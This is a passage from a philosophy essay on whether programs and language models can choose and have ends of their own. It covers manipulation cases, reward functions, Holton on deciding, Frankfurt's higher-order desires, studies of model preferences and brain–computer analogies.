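The stalemate is about freedom and responsibility. It is much less doubtful that Ernie chooses, since he deliberates, judges one act best and does it for that reason. Diana also made a choice, thirty years earlier, but that doesn't mean that he made none. A sceptic who says that a programmer's choice of goal leaves the program with no choice would have to say the same about Ernie.

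The presence of a manipulator may not matter. Pereboom adds a case in which a machine, rather than a person, induces Plum's states, and he thinks Plum is no more responsible than before. In every case, Plum didn't pick his starting point. Galen Strawson holds that free action would require people to have created their own nature from nothing, which nobody could do in any kind of world. If an end had to be one's own in that sense, people would have no ends of their own either.

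### Genes, upbringing and reward functions

People did not pick their genes or their upbringing, so a sceptic who treats programs differently needs a reason. Hakli and Mäkelä offer one in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They think that even if engineers built robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values, the robots might still not be responsible for what they do, because it matters how they got those values.

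They rely on another of Mele's stories. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life, until their dean hires brainwashers who secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now loves the long hours, and would still approve of them if she reflected. Mele says Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. He calls Beth's new values compelled if she can't get rid of them and did not arrange this herself.

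According to Hakli and Mäkelä, every robot that learns has something like a compelled value. Without a reward function, a rule that scores how well it is doing, the robot would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Engineers have to supply this function, and the robot can't get rid of it.

But the brainwashers took away Beth's earlier values, and a new robot has none to lose. Mele addresses this difference by imagining a devil who creates somebody with unsheddable values already in place. That is also a fair description of a newborn baby, who didn't arrange to like milk or hate pain and can't stop. Babies have no engineer, but this doesn't distinguish them from robots, because Hakli and Mäkelä accept that compulsion doesn't need an agent behind it.

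Hakli and Mäkelä have a stronger argument, based on how people later change their values. They describe a strong-willed soldier's son who takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years he grows uncomfortable with the killing, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine a robot doing this. *Designing responsible agents* (2025) argues instead that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, though some theories would make them harder to design. If the mercenary's new ends are his own because he could reconsider the old ones, then where an agent's ends came from matters less than whether it can reconsider them.

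### Judging an act best and deciding to do it

A person who can resist a goal must be able to judge something best without automatically doing it. In Holton (2009), *Free Will V*, the philosopher Richard Holton divides the route from deliberation to action into four stages:

1. Deliberating: considering the options, their likely consequences, and one's desires and plans.
2. Deciding that: judging that one action is best, which produces a belief.
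3. Deciding to: settling on doing it, which produces an intention.
4. Acting on the intention.

A man can judge that it would be best to ring his sister tonight without having decided to ring her. If he opens another beer instead, still thinking that he ought to ring, he acts against his own judgement. Philosophers call this akrasia, and many also call it weakness of will.

A simple maximizing program has no room for it. Its last two lines might be:

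```
best = the move with the highest score
play best
```

One line of code finds the best move and another plays it, but nothing between them could select a different move, so deciding that a move is best and deciding to play it are one step. Turing planned the same arrangement for a child machine, which would start its homework as soon as it classed "Do your homework now" as well established.

Turing also distinguished two kinds of mistake. In an error of functioning, a fault makes a machine do something its designer did not intend, as when the chess program scores move A highest but plays B. In an error of conclusion, the machine works as intended but reaches a false result, as when the program scores a losing move highest and plays it. The man with the beer has made neither kind of mistake, because his nerves are working properly and he is right about his sister.

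Holton himself uses "weakness of will" differently. According to Ginet's review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, the term means unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the very temptations it was meant to withstand. The person may by then have changed their mind about what is best, in which case they are weak-willed but not akratic.

A program can come close to this. Suppose that it can have 5 points at noon or 10 points at three o'clock, and that it values a reward by dividing it by one plus the number of hours until it arrives:

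| Time | Value of 5 points at noon | Value of 10 points at three | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 5/5 = 1 | 10/8 = 1.25 | 10 points at three |
| Noon | 5/1 = 5 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 5 points at noon |

At eight the program plans to wait, and at noon it abandons the plan. But both times it picks the option it scores highest at that moment, so it never acts against its current judgement.

Holton thinks people need a separate step of deciding because they often can't work out which option is best. When several look good and time is short, they have to settle on one without ranking them. They don't have to pick at random, though. Experienced firefighters often make good choices without knowing how they do it. People may even judge an option best only after choosing it. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people judged the right-most of several identical objects the best. Holton finds it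 more plausible that they tended to choose the right-most one first and then inferred that it must be the best.

*Choice in a two systems world* (Vierkant, 2018) explains the puzzle Holton tries to solve in *The Act of Choice*. If choosing is just weighing reasons, there seems to be no room for a further act of choice. Holton answers that a person's earlier beliefs and desires don't determine the choice. Something else about the person may determine it, so his account is compatible with determinism.

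On Holton's account, the maximizing program decides that a move is best but never separately decides to play it. A programmer could easily add that step by having one part of the program rank the moves and another start them, sometimes out of habit and against the ranking. But it would be odd if a tendency to play its second-best move made the program a chooser. A woman who always did what she judged best would still make choices, and Holton agrees that people can use their capacity to choose even when they know what is best. The step matters more for whether an end is one's own than for whether one chooses, because the maximizing program cannot hold back from pursuing its goal.

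### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt, who invented the story of Black and Jones, argued in 1971 that people are distinctive because they care which of their desires move them to act. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. The desire for the drug is first-order, and the desire about that desire is second-order. If this unwilling addict takes the drug, they act on the craving against their own wishes. A willing addict takes the same drug but is glad to have the craving. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on.

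On this view an end can be mine wherever it came from, as long as I want it to move me. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Hakli and Mäkelä quote, defines autonomy similarly, as a capacity to reflect on one's desires and identify with them or change them in light of higher-order values. A chess program is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, because it has no attitude to its goal of winning. To avoid being a wanton, a program would have to represent its own goals, evaluate them, and change the ones it rejected.

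Consider a program that teaches children to read and tries to get as many right answers from them as possible. It could revise this goal in a loop:

1. Record what it asks the children and how they answer.
2. Propose a change to the goal, such as counting only words that the child hasn't seen before.
3. Predict how it would teach if it had the new goal.
4. Score the prediction by how well the child would read an unfamiliar page in June.
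5. If the new goal scores higher than the old one, adopt it. Then return to step 1.

The program might detect that it has been asking easier and easier questions, and stop treating right answers as a goal in themselves. This closely resembles rejecting a desire, except that the program judged the goal by another goal, the reading test in June, which the loop never changes. A programmer could add a standard for judging the test, but the program would then never evaluate that standard.

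Letting a program judge its final goal by that same goal does little to give it ends of its own. A chess program whose only goal is to win would predict fewer wins if it started to value beautiful positions, so it would choose not to value them. A random change could give it a new final goal, but the program would have had no reason to adopt that goal.

Turing noticed a similar puzzle about learning machines. A machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so it seems that learning couldn't change them. He answered that learning changes only rules of a "less pretentious kind" and leaves the others the same.

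People's revisions of their ends seem to stop somewhere too. The mercenary turned against war because killing made him uncomfortable, and he presumably didn't choose to find it uncomfortable. But people have many ends, and can use almost any of them to criticize another. Someone may judge loyalty by kindness one day and kindness by honesty the next. A programmer could copy this by giving a program three standards and letting it weaken any one that was doing harm, judged by the other two. The program still couldn't change the two-against-one rule.

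An article in The Conversation proposes giving an ordinary goal-seeking program one more goal, to assert its independence. Just as a right-handed person can respond to a challenge by writing with the left hand, the program would respond to challenges by doing something it normally wouldn't. This would make the program less predictable, but asserting its independence would still be a goal its programmer gave it.

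### Ends that come from staying alive

Some philosophers and biologists think ends come from being alive. Helen Steward argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that many animals, not only people, settle what will happen by acting, which they couldn't do if the past had already settled it. The neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell traces purpose back to the simplest organisms in *Free Agents* (2023). A living thing must keep working to maintain itself, so some things are good for it and others are bad, regardless of what anyone thinks.

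Johannes Jaeger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that organisms differ from algorithms because an organism first has to find out what in its surroundings matters to it, whereas an algorithm solves a problem that already has a definite form. Things can matter to an organism, they think, because it is constantly rebuilding itself.

Food matters to a bacterium by its nature, because without food it starves and falls apart. A chess program is unchanged after losing a million games, and winning matters in it only because a programmer gave winning a higher score than losing.

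This difference is real, but it is harder to say why it should decide what has ends. A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, and nobody thinks a flame wants to burn. A defender of the biological view could reply that an organism changes what it does when its survival is at risk, but so does a robot that looks for its charger when its battery is low. Running out of energy kills a bacterium, while the robot has less to lose because somebody can recharge it. An engineer could narrow this gap by building a robot that would fall apart unless it found materials and replaced its own parts. That robot would need things for the same reason a bacterium does, and it could still run a deterministic program.

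An organism does not give itself its drives either, since natural selection produced them. If Pereboom is right about the machine that controls Plum, it makes little difference that natural selection has no intentions.

People also have ends that do nothing to keep them alive. A hunger striker risks death for a cause, and that cause is no less the striker's own than the desire to eat. The biological view can explain how creatures with ends first arose, and why nothing we have built so far is much like them. It doesn't show that every end must serve survival, or that something without a life to protect can't have ends.

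### Preferences that nobody wrote

The premise that people gave the program its goal fits a chess program much better than a language model. Developers train a language model on text and then on feedback about its answers, and afterwards they have to investigate what it prefers.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the answers fitted a single scale of value. Suppose that a model picks a new park over a new library 73% of the time, and the library over a new car park 73% of the time. On one common way of building such a scale, the distance between two outcomes is the natural logarithm of the odds, which here is

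ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1

The park is then about two steps above the car park, so the model should pick it about 88% of the time. If it picks the park only half the time, its answers don't fit the scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger models' answers fitted a scale better than the smaller models' did.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences models express change a lot when researchers present the questions differently. This is a serious problem, because if a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, its answer to a question about parks isn't evidence of what it prefers.

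Wording affects people too. Many would accept an operation if told that 90% of patients survive it, but hesitate if told that 10% die. So a model may have a preference even if its answers change with the wording, but the more of those answers the question's layout explains, the less reason there is to infer a preference. Perfect consistency wouldn't be enough to show a preference, since a chess endgame table ranks positions consistently and has no preferences. It would be better evidence if a model gave up points or time to get what it says it prefers, in tasks that don't ask about its preferences.

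If a model has stable preferences that its developers neither wrote nor wanted, then people did not set all its goals. Training still produced those preferences, as upbringing produces many of ours. Frankfurt would also ask whether the model endorses those preferences. We could ask the model, but we won't learn much if its answer changes with the wording of the question.

### Revising ultimate goals as a condition of free will

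*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 critique of List, makes the ability to revise ultimate goals a condition of strong free will. It accepts List's three conditions as necessary but argues that they describe only the lowest of three levels:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | Pursuing fixed goals flexibly, without people intervening along the way |
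| Strong free will | Also being able to revise ultimate goals on the basis of values |
| Moral responsibility | Also being sensitive to norms and able to reflect on reasons |

The paper places self-driving cars and language models doing routine tasks at the first level, and says that no current AI system has reached the second. It argues that revising goals on the basis of values requires caring about those values, and that caring requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride.

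It relies partly on experiments in which people attributed free will to robots only if they took the robots to be conscious. These experiments are evidence of what people mean by "free will", but they can't show that revising one's goals requires feelings. The reading program has no feelings and still changes its goal, though a critic can fairly say that its goal of getting right answers was never an ultimate one.

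The paper also claims that revising goals answers Robert Kane's demand that free agents be the ultimate source of their ends. But if people revise their goals based on their values, Kane can ask where those values came from, and the mercenary's discomfort also had a source.

Another motive is the practical concern that if AI systems count as free, developers will say that the system made the decision, not them, as the paper warns. They may well try, but it would be a poor excuse. A hospital that lets an untrained volunteer set drug doses is responsible for the result, even though the volunteer chose the dose. We can likewise hold developers responsible without denying that their programs choose. The paper doesn't deny this either, since it defines functional autonomy as "a system's ability to choose and adapt without real-time human intervention".

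## Where comparisons between computers and people hold and fail

Some arguments start from a difference between programs and people, such as the argument that a program has no ends of its own because it can't feel guilt or pride. Others start from a likeness, such as the argument that machines can choose because brains are machines and people choose. Both kinds are arguments from analogy. Nobody has found a formula that separates good arguments from analogy from bad ones, but philosophers of science have a fair idea of what goes wrong in the bad ones.

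### Likenesses, differences and open points

In an argument from analogy, we notice that two things are alike in some ways and that one of them has a further feature, and conclude that the other probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains how the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because they resemble ours. For Mars, with some differences added, the table might look like this:

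| | Earth | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Known likenesses | Orbits the sun, turns on its axis, has a moon | Orbits the sun, turns on its axis, has moons |
| Known differences | Mild, with oceans | Very cold and dry |
| Open point | Has life | Has life? |

Counting the likenesses between two things and subtracting the differences can give absurd results. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "is the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared rules give us no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

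Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the known likenesses and the further feature. This is a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. His argument was good, though he knew of no cause linking the twelve features to this attraction. Hesse also rejected any analogy that fails on an essential point, but which points are essential depends on the conclusion. More recently, Paul Bartha first works out how the likenesses lead to the further feature in the familiar case, then checks whether the other case lacks anything this connection needs. Other differences don't count against the conclusion.

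Even a difference that seems to meet this standard may not matter, because something else may do the same job. Fish need gills to live in the sea, but whales live there without them by coming up for air.

### From brains to machines and back

If a brain counts as a machine and people choose, then at least one kind of machine can choose, but this doesn't show that a computer can. Searle accepted that we are machines and still denied that running a program could make a computer understand anything. To reach a conclusion about a chess program, we need a likeness between it and people that is relevant to choosing. Obeying physical law isn't enough, since a rolling rock obeys it too. Comparing options and acting on the result is a better candidate, because it is much of what people do when they choose. This likeness supports the claim that a program that searches through moves can choose, but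 not the same claim about a thermostat.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds among different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Programmers say that a computer remembers a number or chooses a value, but they borrowed these words from talk about people, and sharing a word doesn't show that the relations are the same. To find that out, we have to look at how the computer works.

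The opposite argument, that computers are too unlike brains to choose, works only if choosing depends on some difference between them. Awareness and the need to stay alive are two candidates. But people also point out that we can copy and reset a program, that it works in digital steps, and that it stops learning.

### The same offer twice

A programmer can save the complete state of a program, let it choose, restore the saved state and let it choose again. A chess program will make the same move each time. A language model on a busy server may give different answers, but engineers can set it up to give the same one. Nobody can rerun a person like this, and people often respond differently when they get the same offer a second time.

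Suppose a nurse can spend August working extra shifts for good pay or taking a holiday. The first year, she takes the work. The next year she gets the same offer, remembers how tired she was by September, and takes the holiday. Now suppose a program controls a character in a computer game who gets the same offer in both years. The program gives the work 7 points and the holiday 5, but takes 3 points off the work if it has a record of the character working the previous August.

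| | First offer | Second offer, no memory of the first | Second offer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Work | Unknown | Holiday |
| Program | Work (7 against 5) | Work (7 against 5) | Holiday (4 against 5) |

Both the program and the nurse change their answers when they keep their memories. Without those memories, the program repeats its answer, but we don't know what the nurse would do. People who take the program's repetition as proof that it doesn't choose are probably comparing the program without its memory to the nurse with hers.

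To find out whether a person would act the same way again in the same situation, we would have to restore her memories, her health, her bank balance and even the weather. The closest real case may be transient global amnesia, in which people cannot form new memories for some hours. They often ask the same question repeatedly in almost the same words, which suggests that people repeat themselves a good deal when they can't remember what they have just done. It isn't an exact rerun, because their brains and surroundings keep changing.

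If the world is deterministic, a nurse who takes work instead of a holiday would do the same in every exact rerun of the situation. If it isn't, she might sometimes take the holiday, but chance wouldn't make her able to choose, just as it wouldn't make a program able to choose.

Even if someone really had been resetting her, that wouldn't mean she wasn't making choices. In the film Groundhog Day, a town repeats the same day, and everyone except the main character does the same things each time until he interferes. Viewers don't conclude that the townspeople have stopped making choices.

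Resetting doesn't explain one difference in the example. A programmer decided in advance that a summer of work would subtract 3 points. The nurse might have found that the night shifts were the best part of her year and wanted to work again, without anybody planning it.

### Learning that stops after training

Developers usually train a language model and then fix its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another, so its conversations with users don't change them. The neuroscientist Romain Brette writes in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from a book published in 2026, that the person who builds a model of a neural network decides which quantities stay fixed while it runs. In a brain, the strengths of the connections between neurons are among the things that keep changing.

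A language model can still use new information after training. It has access to what came earlier in a conversation, and some chatbots save notes from one conversation and read them in the next. If the notes included how tired the nurse was in September, a chatbot might give her different advice the second year, even with the same weights.

Lifelong learning matters less to whether someone chooses than to what they choose later. The nurse's first answer can't have been a choice because of what she learned during the following year. A man with severe amnesia can still pick a meal from a menu, although he won't remember tomorrow whether he liked it. But if the nurse could never learn from how things turned out, she couldn't come to regret the extra shifts or stop caring so much about money. A program with fixed weights may be limited in this way, which is a reason to doubt that it can revise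 its ends, but it can still compare options by the ends it has.

### Mortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton traces many of the differences between computers and brains to one design decision. Engineers make digital hardware so precise that the same software runs the same way on different machines. Hinton explains that this precision takes a lot of energy, but it allows a model to be run on another machine if the original is destroyed.

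Hinton describes an alternative that is closer to biology. A low-power analog computer, which works with continuously varying quantities, could learn to exploit the quirks of its own circuits. What it learned would work only on that hardware and be lost when the hardware failed, so Hinton calls this mortal computation. A newer machine could learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs. Hinton compares this to education, which he calls slow and painful.

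Digital copies of a network can share what they learn much faster than people can. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies that study different data. The first copy's data would raise the weight by 0.04, and the second's would lower it by 0.02. The average change is a rise of 0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51, and each benefits from data it has never processed. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

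In a 2025 talk summarized in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton suggested that being immortal may give digital systems a different outlook on life. It could change what they have to lose. A climber with a backup of her whole mind might take more risks, unless she thought the backup would be somebody else. But a choice can have low stakes, as when people choose between brands of soap. A mortal chess machine might compare moves using its own peculiar circuits, and a digital one might compare the same moves on replaceable hardware. The lack of a backup would be an odd reason to say that only the mortal machine chose.

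### One history or thousands of copies

A person has one body and one history, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Without randomness, exact copies give the same answer to the same question.

If a thousand copies of a program advise the nurse to take the holiday, their agreement counts as only one opinion. The existence of copies can also affect which option is best, as when two copies of a program must each cooperate or defect. And if one copy does damage, it may be hard to say whether to blame that copy, all of them, or only the company.

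None of this affects whether each copy chooses. Suppose an exact duplicate of the nurse lived on a distant planet and accepted the same extra shifts at the same moment. The nurse on Earth would still have chosen hers. In any case, copies of a chatbot soon stop being identical, because each gets different messages.

### Digital steps and noisy brains

A digital computer goes from one definite state to the next, whereas the voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain are noisy and vary continuously. The voltages in a computer chip vary too, but engineers design the circuits so that small variations make no difference.

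In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers argues that this difference matters less than it seems, because no biological system could realistically depend on infinite precision. If noise moves a neuron's voltage up or down by a tenth of a millivolt, a difference of a millionth of a millivolt can't reliably affect what the neuron does, so a program that tracks the voltage to six decimal places leaves out nothing the neuron could use. A tiny difference might still grow until the simulated nurse took the holiday and the real one took the work. But the real nurse might also have taken the holiday if the noise in her brain had been slightly different.

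Continuous processes can also make comparisons without digital steps. A pair of scales, for example, tips towards the heavier side. In a delivery robot, two voltages could represent the lengths of two routes, and a simple circuit could turn the robot towards the route with the lower voltage. Raising one of the voltages could change which way the robot went, just as changing a number in a digital planner would. Digital and continuous systems can therefore do the same job by different means, as gills and lungs do.

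### Whether the brain is a computer

Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, argues that the brain is not literally a computer. He defines a computer as programmable machinery that carries out instructions somebody has provided. We can't divide a brain into fixed machinery and changeable instructions, because everything in it changes. Nobody writes its instructions either. Natural selection has no goal, and although a cat's brain changes as the cat learns, the cat can't program itself to play chess. The brain surgeon Wilder Penfield believed that the brain was literally a computer, but he also believed that a separate mind programmed it.

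Brette was replying to Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who think the dispute is about what the word "computer" means. They define a computer as "some physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function", where a computable function is one that some program could work out. Brette objects that a heap of electronic parts can also do this "in theory", if somebody wires it up correctly, but nobody calls the heap a computer.

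This objection succeeds against the wording, but a brain is less like the heap than Brette suggests. Somebody would have to rewire the heap for each new task, whereas an educated person with a pencil and enough paper and time can just follow new instructions. Brette accepts that such a person might be a computer in a trivial sense, since in the seventeenth century the word meant a person who did calculations. But he says this doesn't show that all thinking is calculation of that kind.

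Much of the dispute depends on definitions, as Richards and Lillicrap say, but whether the brain runs algorithms, meaning procedures made up of a finite set of elementary operations, is a question of fact. Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience*, compares a row of dominoes with a tent. The laws of physics determine what happens when someone pushes either one, but only the dominoes respond in something like a series of steps. Similarly, a computer can simulate a neuron by changing its voltage in small numerical steps, but a real neuron's voltage doesn't change that way. To show that the brain runs an algorithm, researchers would have to identify the elementary operations in the brain itself.

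Knowing whether the brain is a computer would not tell us whether programs can choose. A chess machine with permanent wiring can't be programmed, so it isn't a computer by Brette's definition, but it can compare moves just as a programmed machine does. And if the brain turns out to compare restaurants without running an algorithm, that will show there is more than one way to compare things. Chalmers also considers it unimportant whether the brain is a computer, and thinks it matters which computations the brain carries out.

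### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle compared simulated understanding to a simulated rainstorm long before Seth made a similar comparison with a simulated brain. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, so Searle asked why anyone should think that a computer simulation of understanding actually understands anything. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, makes a similar argument about a furnace. A computer can simulate a furnace, but heating is a physical process, not a computation, and Harnad thinks the same is true of cognition.

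Some simulations do produce the real thing, however. If a program simulates a clerk who adds up a bill, it produces a total that a shopkeeper can charge. William Rapaport's University at Buffalo lecture notes, *Are Computer Programs Scientific Theories*, suggest that a simulation of information is generally that information. Not everyone would accept the clerk example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which computers only simulate thought, and on this view their calculations aren't real either. The program may not know that its symbols stand for numbers, but its total is still correct, whereas simulated rain doesn't water a garden.

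Chalmers says the difference lies in what each thing depends on. Flying depends on height, so an aeroplane on the ground isn't flying, no matter how its parts interact. Digestion depends on chemistry, so it would stop if someone gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with metal. But if a property depends only on the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, any system with the same pattern has that property, including a simulation that reproduces the pattern.

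Chalmers argues that most mental properties, and even conscious experience, depend only on this pattern. He imagines a person with a silicon circuit installed beside one of the circuits in their brain. The two circuits do the same job, and a switch determines which one is in use. If experience depended on the material, flipping the switch might change what the person sees from red to blue. But the person would go on saying and doing the same things, and so could never notice the change, which Chalmers finds absurd. The argument will not convince someone who thinks that noticing itself takes more than the right pattern of causes and effects.

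Choosing seems more like adding up a bill, which a computer can actually do, than like raining, which it can only simulate, because a system can represent and compare options whatever it is made of. The game character's holiday is only simulated, but the program really does compare 4 with 5. If choosing also requires conscious experience, whether a simulation could choose depends on whether Chalmers is right about experience.

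A simulation can also leave out the comparison between options. Suppose a supermarket simulates 1,000 customers, each with a 70% chance of buying tea and a 30% chance of buying coffee. About 700 of them will buy tea, which may closely match real sales, but the program doesn't compare tea with coffee for any of them. If it instead weighs the price of each drink against how much a customer likes it, it does compare them. Rapaport describes a range of simulations, from those that match only a system's inputs and outputs to those that also reproduce its algorithms and data in full. The supermarket can use a program that matches only the sales figures to decide how much tea to order, but that program doesn't choose tea, just as a table of chess moves doesn't choose a move.
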